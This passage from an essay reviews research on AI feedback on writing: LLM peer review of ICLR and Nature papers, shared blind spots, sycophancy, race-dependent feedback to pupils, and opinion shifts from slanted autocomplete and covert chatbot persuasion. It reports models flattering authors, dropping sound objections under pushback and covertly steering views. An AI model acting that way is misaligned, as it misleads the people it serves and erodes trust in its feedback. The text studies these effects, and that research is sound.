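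These experiments probably overstate the similarity that authors encounter. Baumann and colleagues used a single prompt, and the AI reviews were about three times as long as ordinary ICLR reviews. Greater length alone makes embeddings more similar. They also examined all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026. Across papers, the reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the others, and about half of that difference disappeared among reviews of similar length. No stock phrase appeared in 1 percent or more of the reviews they sampled. Reviewers use different models and prompts, and some presumably edit the output.

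Embeddings are also poor at detecting repeated criticisms. Gusev found that the embedding similarity of reviews of the same paper barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap at ICLR rose most.

### What AI reviewers stress and neglect

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the criteria used in human and AI-generated reviews of about 9,000 ICLR papers, with one review of each kind per paper. The human reviews were 58 percent more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32 percent more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI reviews were 136 percent more likely to mention reproducibility and 84 percent more likely to mention scalability, meaning whether a method would still work on larger problems. Because each paper received both kinds of review, differences between papers cannot explain these results.

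A model may overlook unclear prose because it can follow writing that would confuse a human reader. This would be a serious omission in a critique of an op-ed, whose readers can stop reading. But most authors who used PAT said that it made their writing clearer, so a model can evidently help with clarity when a tool directs it to.

Gusev's figures show a similar shift over time. Complaints about clarity fell from 24 percent of ICLR criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10 percent in 2027, while complaints about statistical rigour rose from 2 to 7 percent. Some of the fall may be due to clearer papers, since many authors now use AI to tidy their prose before they submit.

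In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR papers. The models complained more often than people did that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods, while people complained more often about how much computing a method needed. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None of them rated papers chosen for talks higher than those chosen for posters, although the human reviewers did. That last comparison is partly circular, because organisers see the human ratings when they choose the talks.

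Models neglected computing costs in one study and stressed scalability in another, which is odd because the two concerns are closely related. The studies used different categories, and Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews that people had submitted, probably produced with many different models and prompts. Gusev also cites *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) as evidence that the content of critiques differs between versions of a model. A list of what models overlook may therefore be out of date a year later.

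Models also focus on different parts of a text than people do. According to Gusev's summary, *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) found that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from the appendix, where authors put secondary material. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11.3 percent in 2026 to 27.6 percent in 2027. A human reviewer short of time may never open the appendix, so some of these comments must catch real errors that people would miss. But an author with little time to revise might spend it on details that hardly affect the main argument.

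The scientists who worked with Kim, Yoon and colleagues made 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The largest group, 54 comments, concerned ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 correctly objected that a particle physics paper did not release enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, but the expert replied that the physicists keep this information inside CERN, the laboratory where they work, and that nobody expects them to publish it. Another 37 comments were about AI reviewers saying something was missing when it was in the paper. In one case, Claude said that a study of air pollution ignored a known bias, which the researchers had in fact corrected with their own equation.

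Training on AI-written reviews could reinforce some of these habits. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that such training narrowed the range of a model's ratings and made its comments less diverse. The experiment covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and developers can filter their training data. But published reviews are an obvious source of that data, and MELD now flags most of ICLR's reviews as AI-written.

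### Human reviewers also miss things

Human reviewers are erratic and also miss a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. In 1990, Fiske and Fogg found that two reviewers of the same paper usually had no critical point in common.

A single model misses no more than a single person does. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, one AI reviewer raised 27 percent of a human reviewer's points, and another human reviewer raised 26 percent. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPT-5 review of an ICLR paper covered 52 percent of the weaknesses raised by the human reviewers, while a human review covered 27 percent of those raised by the other human reviewers. Much of GPT-5's advantage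 came from making more points, typically 36 per review compared with 11 in the human ones. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 and the human reviewers did about equally well. GPT-5 also covered more of the essential criticisms (46 percent) than of the minor ones (12 percent).

Ratings are harder to interpret. Baumann and colleagues found that the ratings GPT-5.1 and Claude gave to the 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The human reviewers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with one another, so the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. The low correlation between models and people therefore doesn't show that either group detects something the other misses. The unusual result is that the models agreed with each other much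 more closely than the human reviewers did.

Perhaps the AI and human ratings measure the same quality, and the AI ratings are just more consistent. If so, a standard formula predicts a correlation between them of √(0.49 × 0.14), or about 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.26 for GPT but only 0.12 for Claude. A sample of 60 papers is too small to show whether the models agree because their ratings track quality or only because they have similar preferences.

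The models also gave higher ratings, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people. Most of this difference does not seem to carry over when reviewers use AI in practice. Among the ICLR reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues examined, the average rating was 4.43 in AI-generated reviews and 4.13 in human ones.

Averaged human ratings were better than averaged AI ratings at predicting which ICLR papers would be accepted. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average than a randomly chosen rejected one 82 percent of the time with human ratings and 71 percent with AI ratings. However, most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews to average. Among papers with at least two of each, the figures were 80 and 75 percent.

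The reply about human error is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks a model is a worse critic than a person, but it doesn't remove the worry about shared blind spots. Human reviewers mostly miss different things, so each additional one tells the author something new. People do share some blind spots, and models can make up for some of these. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study checked the computer code that authors had submitted and found errors. One scientist was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

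This evidence suggests that a mixture of human and AI critics works best. Points from an AI reviewer and a human reviewer matched in 5 percent of pairs, not much more than the 3 percent for two human reviewers. An author would thus lose little variety if a model replaced one of three human reviewers, but a good deal if it replaced all three. The nurse has no editor, so her chatbot can only add to the objections she hears.

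### Blind spots in public argument

No study has measured what AI critics of op-eds or forum posts regularly overlook, so what follows is inference. Local knowledge is the most likely candidate. In the CERN example, a model applied a general standard where a specialist knew the local custom, and a city has many more unwritten customs than a laboratory. The nurse could learn from a model what happened when other cities abolished fares, but not that drivers already let her patients ride free, unless someone had put that in writing.

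AI critics also lack first-hand experience. A bus driver who read the column might object that arguments over fares are the only thing keeping drunk passengers off the last bus. A model might produce the same objection if the columnist asked what a driver would say, since drivers do write online. But the driver would know from experience which of many possible complaints mattered on the city's buses, while the model's choice would be a guess.

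Missing objections may be hardest to notice when they rest on unusual values rather than facts. Suppose a reader thinks that people should pay something for every public service, however little, because paying makes them feel entitled to complain about it. A model can state this view but may never rank it among the five objections most worth mentioning. The cleanliness debate in *Argument Collapse* offers some support for this, since all five models' essays left out religious purification. But a model might search more widely when someone asks it for objections than when it writes an essay.

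The nurse's friends would have blind spots too. Her colleagues at the clinic meet the patients who can't afford the bus but seldom meet the taxpayers who would fund it, so a model might represent the taxpayers better than her colleagues do. The concern is greatest for considerations that only a few people could raise and that disappear if authors stop asking those people.

Researchers could test these guesses by having several models criticise published newspaper columns, collecting the letters readers sent in reply, and counting the good objections that readers raised but no model did. If those objections came mostly from people with local knowledge, first-hand experience or unusual values, that would support the guesses. The columns would have to be recent enough that the letters were not in the models' training data.

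## Flattery in AI feedback and its effect on authors

A model can also leave out a fault it can find. Suppose the nurse pastes her column on free buses into a chatbot and mentions that she is proud of it. The chatbot calls the column compelling and suggests a stronger last line. A colleague pastes in the same column, mentions that he finds it weak, and gets a list of problems, starting with the ridership figures. Because both people submitted the same text, a consistent difference like this would come from what they said about it, which is sycophancy.

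### Flattery, tact and honest agreement

Sycophancy in comments on a draft takes four main forms, and each resembles something a good critic might do.

| Form | Sycophantic response to the nurse | Honest response that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Unearned praise | The model calls her evidence rigorous, although her figures compare a pandemic year with an ordinary one | It praises the story about her patients, which is good, and questions the figures |
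| Agreement with the author's view | It supports free buses because she does, and would oppose them for an opponent | It supports free buses whoever asks |
| Adoption of the author's framing | She asks how to show that cost keeps people off the bus, and it helps without asking whether cost does | It helps, but adds that slow buses may be the reason |
| Withdrawal of a sound objection | She insists that the figures are fine, and it apologises and drops the objection | She shows that she has replaced the pandemic year, and it drops the objection |

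A critic can word a fault tactfully and still make it clear, but sycophancy may keep the author from learning about it at all. For example, "One of these years was 2020, so I'd look for another" is gentle and tells the author everything she needs to know.

One can tell sycophancy from justified agreement by changing something irrelevant to the merits, such as who wrote the draft or which side the user favours, and seeing whether the assessment changes. This test works less well for judging whether a model should accept the user's framing. A nurse who asks for a livelier opening to her piece on transport doesn't want a debate about transport economics, and the model should usually just answer her request. Accepting her framing becomes sycophantic when it rests on a doubtful assumption that her conclusion depends on.

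Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise* that a model may praise people excessively while disagreeing with them, or agree with them without any praise. An author whose chatbot never gushes therefore can't conclude that its criticism is frank.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Flattery can enter a model's training when people compare alternative answers. Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse in one answer that her figures are misleading, and in the other that she makes a moving case. An evaluator with no time to look up ridership can't tell whether the criticism is right, and so may choose the warmer answer. Developers then train a reward model to predict such choices, and it learns to score agreement somewhat higher on any topic. When they adjust the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, agreement is an easy way to raise the score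 on almost any request, while a real fault is hard to find and pointing it out may not raise the score at all, so a slight preference among the evaluators can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

The best-known evidence for this account is a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Fortune (2026) quotes the paper's description of sycophancy as a "general behavior of AI assistants", probably caused in part by such preferences.

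*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a newer experiment, measured how instructing a model to be objective affects people's approval of it. In the experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with GPT-5.4-mini. Each person was randomly assigned to the default model, one of two versions instructed to be agreeable, or an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the default model.

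Yet the objective version was much better at sticking to correct answers. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version with wrong or alternative answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with 81.9 percent of its answers correct, the default model with 59.6 percent, and the more agreeable of the two sycophantic versions with 8.7 percent. Without this pressure, all the versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions, so the instructions had not changed the model's knowledge. Training on those approval ratings would move a model away from the version that best keeps to correct answers when an author pushes back. However, people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions could have changed both.

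More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the agreeable versions no higher than the default model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. People seem to prefer an agreeable model to a challenging one, but today's models may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, market pressure would tend to keep sycophancy near its present level rather than steadily increase it.

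### How models score

Sharma and colleagues tested whether models changed their feedback on a text when the user added a remark such as "I really like" it. The feedback became more positive when the user said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it. Naveed and Fain repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini with arguments, poems and mathematical work, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the feedback was more positive with the remark or without it. The table leaves out ties, so 50 percent would mean that the remark made no difference.

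| User's remark | More positive feedback, default model | More positive feedback, objective version |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

Authors usually make it obvious that a draft is theirs when they ask for feedback, so the second row applies to most AI critique. Some of the extra warmth may be tact, because the judge rated how positive the feedback was, not whether it left out faults. The same paper's test of framing is better evidence that the substance changes. The default model accepted the user's assumptions without question in 50.5 percent of its responses to thousands of requests for advice and statements of opinion. The objective version did so in 20.3 percent, so the default model could evidently question more assumptions than it did.

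Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated how much praise each response contained and how much the situation warranted, and counted any surplus as excessive. The warranted amount depends on how good the contribution is and how much one would expect from that person. Solving a simple sum warrants praise for a five-year-old, for example, but not for an engineer. By this measure, 12.0 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 percent from GPT-5.4 and 32.3 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise.

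The averages obscure how much excessive praise varied by subject. Claude praised excessively in 0.3 percent of responses on chemistry and 1.3 percent on economics, but in 41.9 percent on moral reasoning, where the rate was 53.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for DeepSeek. In one case, Claude called a therapist's answer nuanced and said most people would not reach it naturally, although the therapist's whole justification was that "being there seems better than walking away".

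A model can overpraise a weak moral argument more easily than a bad chemistry answer, because the chemistry answer is right or wrong. Most op-eds argue about what people should do, so columnists can expect more unearned praise than chemists, and they will get it for the parts of their work that are hardest to check. The exact rates of unearned praise depend on where one draws the line between encouragement and flattery. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same responses as the researchers agreed with them only moderately about which praise was excessive.

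These tests mostly use short exchanges with a stranger, but someone who routinely uses AI critique may have months of conversations with the same chatbot. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 American students who used a study chatbot for two weeks as they would any other, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without this history, and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what a chatbot has learned about its user, raised this rate by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations themselves raised it by 25 percent, while the profile made no clear difference.

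GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model they tested, showed no significant change with either. Memory has often made models more agreeable, but it doesn't have to. Jain and colleagues also tested how two of the models explained political topics. When a model could accurately infer a student's politics from the history, its explanations reflected that student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A columnist who shows a chatbot her opinions every week gives it plenty of material for such inferences.

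### What agreeable feedback does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people in conflict with someone they knew. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. The models still affirmed the writers' actions in 51 percent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one person who asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intentions "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

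The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a model over eight turns. People who got a sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than people who got a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects were roughly twice as large. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference. The harm seems to have come from the endorsement itself, which suggests that a critic can be tactful without causing it.

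Flattery may also make an author less willing to revise a column, because revising it means admitting that something was wrong with it. But nobody else has seen her draft yet, so admitting a fault hurts her pride less than it would hurt the pride of someone who has quarrelled with a sister. The study also compared two kinds of AI advice, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler, rather than from flattery making them surer than they would have been without any advice.

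Flattery's effect on political opinions is more relevant to most op-eds. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Everyone rated their opinion and certainty before and after the conversation.

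Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also came to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People considered the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. These results come from models specially instructed to flatter or challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the ordinary models in these experiments had no effect on attitudes.

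In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts were the main reason opinions became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An author on guard against compliments could therefore be watching for the less harmful part of sycophancy. The nurse may discount "What a moving piece", but five examples of cities where free buses worked will look to her like research.

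In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that examples chosen to fit a person's view can mislead even a perfectly rational person. They imagine a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, becoming more confident in a hypothesis when it predicts the evidence better than its rival does. The reasoner tells a chatbot which hypothesis seems likeliest, and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. If the reasoner takes them for a fair sample, each one raises confidence, even though the chatbot would have found fitting examples whether the hypothesis was true or false.

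Suppose the nurse thinks cost and slowness are equally likely to be the main reason people avoid the bus (the numbers here are invented). She happens to mention cost, and the chatbot responds with five cities where more people took the bus once it was free. In a fair sample, each such city would be twice as likely to turn up if cost were the main reason, so five of them raise her odds from even to 32 to 1, and she is now 97 percent sure. Had she mentioned slowness, the chatbot would have found five cities where faster buses attracted passengers, and she would be 97 percent sure of that instead. If a hundred people in her position split evenly between the two guesses, their average belief in each explanation stays at 50 percent, but every one of them becomes nearly certain. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, on average, such a group gets no nearer the truth while each member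 grows more confident.

In a test of this idea, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. Participants stated a guess, saw another sequence from a chatbot, and guessed again, three times in all. Of those shown random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent of those shown sequences chosen to fit their guess and 5.9 percent of those using an ordinary GPT-5.1. People's confidence rose about as much with the ordinary GPT-5.1 as with the chatbots instructed to confirm or flatter.

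Only 14.1 percent of people shown sequences chosen to contradict their guess found the rule, which was not reliably better than with sequences chosen to confirm it. Perhaps people who saw 2-8-14 gave up "rises by two" for "rises by equal steps", which is also wrong. An author who asks only for opposing evidence also gets a selected sample, and may do better to ask what happened in every city that tried free buses. But this was a five-minute number puzzle that most people in every group failed, and the nurse would learn more from real evidence about buses.

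Only one of these experiments tested whether flattery makes a text worse, and it found no such effect. In Naveed and Fain's second trial, 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after at least two rounds of comments from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The model had instructions not to write or rewrite anything, so the trial tested critique alone. People with the objective version added about 15 words per email, and those with the default model added about 9. An AI grader scored the emails out of 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.30 points, and the final scores did not differ detectably between versions of the model.

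The trial was too small to rule out a difference of about half that average gain, and an email about headphones has fewer weaknesses for flattery to hide than a column does. The trial of opinion discussions is also suggestive, because people lost confidence in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version but only 3.6 percent with the default model. Some of that loss of confidence may have been unwarranted, but authors have little reason to check a claim they never doubt.

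### Feedback that depends on who the author is

A model that adapts its comments to an author's mood may also adapt them to the author's identity. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils. They submitted each essay many times, changing only a sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Black", and identified which words became more or less common in the comments.

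AI feedback included more comments about claims and evidence when pupils were described as White. When they were described as Black, it used words such as "powerful" and "excellent" more often, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Comments for pupils described as Hispanic focused on correct English and family. A girl might be told "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" while a boy was asked for more evidence. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, describes the feedback on an essay about alien life. It advised a pupil described as high-achieving to address counterarguments, but when the same essay was presented as a struggling pupil's work, it corrected spelling and rewrote one unclear sentence.

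Tan and colleagues compare the combination of extra praise and withheld criticism to a known habit of some teachers, who go easy on minority students for fear of seeming racist. As with flattery, the student doesn't learn what is wrong with her argument.

The twenty words most typical of comments to Black pupils rose from about 1.0 percent of the vocabulary when the prompt didn't describe the pupil to about 2.9 percent when it described the pupil as Black. The researchers picked those words because they were distinctive in the same set of comments, so some increase was inevitable, and the words on the lists are more informative than the size of the increase. When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Sparks notes that the study did not include the newest models, which may behave better.

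Vennemeyer and colleagues treat praise as warranted partly by what one expects of the person. Tan and colleagues show that such expectations can go badly wrong. Both can be right if the critic keeps encouragement separate from criticism. A nervous beginner may deserve more encouragement than a professional for the same column, but its faults don't depend on who wrote it, and newspaper readers will judge its argument without making allowances for a beginner.

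Advice based on identity can also make writing within a group more alike. GPT-3.5 suggested that a pupil described as Black write about how community service can empower "young Black leaders". If every Black pupil followed that suggestion, their essays would become more similar to one another and less similar to White pupils' essays. The nurse may never tell her chatbot her sex or race, but her column mentions her job and patients, and a memory profile could contain her sex and race.

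### Pull towards the model and flattery away from it

The evidence on homogenization suggests that models lead authors towards the same arguments, while the evidence on flattery suggests that models move authors further in the direction they were already going. Both can happen at once, and the effect on the range of views depends on which is stronger.

This illustration uses invented numbers. A model's default is the position it takes without information about the user's view. In this example, the default is to support a trial of free buses on one route. Each draft is measured by its distance from that default, which is positive if the draft goes further in favour of free buses. Feedback multiplies the distance by (1 − a + b), where a is the strength of the pull towards the default and b is the strength of flattery.

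| Draft | Before feedback | After, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 | After, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish all fares | +10 | +8 | +12 |
| Abolish fares for patients | +5 | +4 | +6 |
| Raise fares | −10 | −8 | −12 |

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, every distance shrinks by a fifth, and so does the spread of views. When b is greater than a, the spread widens. If they are equal, nobody moves, so a study that finds no change in diversity may have missed two strong effects that cancel out.

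Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes close to measuring this balance. They gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with the extra-sycophantic chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 percent had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

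Extra sycophancy weakened this effect, and the choices then differed about as much as they did without AI. In the illustration's terms, a was greater than b for the ordinary chatbot and about equal to b for the extra-sycophantic one. Even a one-sided set of arguments apparently contained enough new material to change people's minds. Some of the movement was convergence by correction, because answers to questions with a right answer became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate.

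Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots did make opinions more extreme, perhaps because of the topics. Most Americans have heard the arguments about abortion and gun control many times, so a model has little new information to change their minds, and they resist flattery less. Few people have thought much about an unfamiliar investment problem. They have probably thought more about the subject of a column on local bus fares, but less than about abortion or gun control.

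Both forces may be weaker when authors receive only critique. A comment can pull the nurse towards the model's default only if she revises her column to suit it, and authors reject many comments. Praise can persuade her to leave the draft alone, which prevents the pull but doesn't move her further from that default. It would widen the spread of views only if it made her confident enough to strengthen her claims. Authors are also more committed to their positions than the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, who had stated a leaning a minute earlier, so the pull on authors is probably weaker.

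AI feedback can make texts more alike in style but more extreme in position, because a model may have strong stylistic habits and still support whichever side the user is on. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study, for example, came across as more alike on most characteristics but also as more extreme. If the nurse and an opponent of free buses both accepted a model's wording and encouragement, they could end up writing in the same brisk, confident prose, while she called any fare an injustice and he called free buses theft from taxpayers. A measure based on text embeddings might show only that their columns had become more similar.

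## Whether AI assistance changes what authors believe

Flattery leaves an author's opinion unchanged or strengthens it, but other comments from a model can change her mind. Suppose the nurse's chatbot points out that many bus passengers can afford the fare, and that a free pass for poor residents would cost the city less than free buses for everyone. She might rewrite her column to argue for the pass because she thinks the newspaper will prefer that version, but still want free buses for everyone. She might come to prefer the pass without being able to say why, perhaps because she has spent an evening writing about it. Or she might prefer it because it would leave money for the evening buses her patients need, and keep that view after a colleague objects that many poor people never apply for such passes.

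AI critique can change an author's text but not her opinion, change her opinion without reasons she can defend, or change it for reasons she can state and defend. Only the third is clearly the purpose of criticism, though the others aren't always bad. A column can become more accurate while its author's beliefs stay the same, and people sometimes arrive at a better opinion by luck. But an author who can't defend her new view can't know whether it is better.

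People readily find reasons for an opinion they already hold, so a stated reason may not be what changed their mind. One test is to take the reason away. If the nurse wants the pass because it would pay for evening buses, she should reconsider when she learns that the council would spend the savings on roads. If she immediately produces another reason, the first one probably wasn't what persuaded her. Experiments on writing assistants measure what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards, but they don't test people's reasons in this way.

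### Slanted autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The researchers had instructed the model, without telling participants, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

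The assistant changed the posts more than it changed opinions. Judges who read the posts sentence by sentence found that they leaned towards the view the assistant was promoting, by a d of about 0.5. In a survey afterwards, the writers' opinions leaned the same way by about 0.2. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45 percent said it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Some people had evidently accepted text from the assistant that they didn't believe, and the posts of those who finished fastest leaned furthest.

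*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without AI help, and another got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no suggestions while they wrote.

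In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who wrote with AI autocomplete suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. A list of the arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

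About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random group, since they had chosen to refuse the suggestions. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so one would expect those who refused to be more hostile to testing than average. This suggests that an assistant can shift an author's opinions even if she writes every word herself.

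In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the positions its suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

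Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. They could probably have given reasons for their new opinions, but because they didn't know their opinions had changed, they couldn't have explained the change.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possible explanations. Someone who has just written in favour of testing may adjust her opinion to match her essay. She may have had no firm opinion and infer one from what she wrote. Or the arguments for testing may be easier to remember when she takes the survey. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and they measured opinions only in the short term.

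Like the list of arguments, and unlike autocomplete, a critique arrives all at once and the author reads it before she writes, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect. But she then has to write something in response, and all three explanations depend on what a person has just been writing or thinking about. The nurse wrote the new paragraph on lost fares herself, but she spent an hour thinking about the cost of free buses and no time on their benefits because of the chatbot's comment.

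### Covert and open argument

A much longer experiment found almost no effect from covert influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation about the policy. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

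This is compatible with the autocomplete results. Everyone in those experiments wrote about the disputed issue, saw slanted text as they typed, and then answered a survey. People going about their lives may rarely mention a given economic policy to a chatbot, which would have given the covert version few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

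An author who asks for criticism starts the conversation herself, by pasting in 800 words on a topic and asking what is wrong with her view. In that respect AI critique is closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of stealth, though the purpose of a chatbot's comments on a draft isn't usually to convert the author.

When models are used to persuade people, they are now very good at it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the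 models moved them by 4.6 points more. Models also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and a model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

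This matters for critique because a model can easily return fifteen objections to a column. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases, the nurse could change her mind about free buses for reasons she can defend. In the third, she would change it only because there were so many objections.

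Most of the effect also wears off. The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nobody has yet found evidence of such persuasion outside studies. But a columnist acts on her opinion within days. A column calling for a low-income pass stays in print even if she later changes her mind, and having argued for the pass in public may make her slower to change it back.

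### The slant of ordinary models

Jakesch and Williams-Ceci deliberately slanted their assistants. Judges found that 86 percent of the full sentences that Jakesch's assistant suggested supported the intended side. How far the results apply to ordinary models depends on how slanted those models' suggestions are by default.

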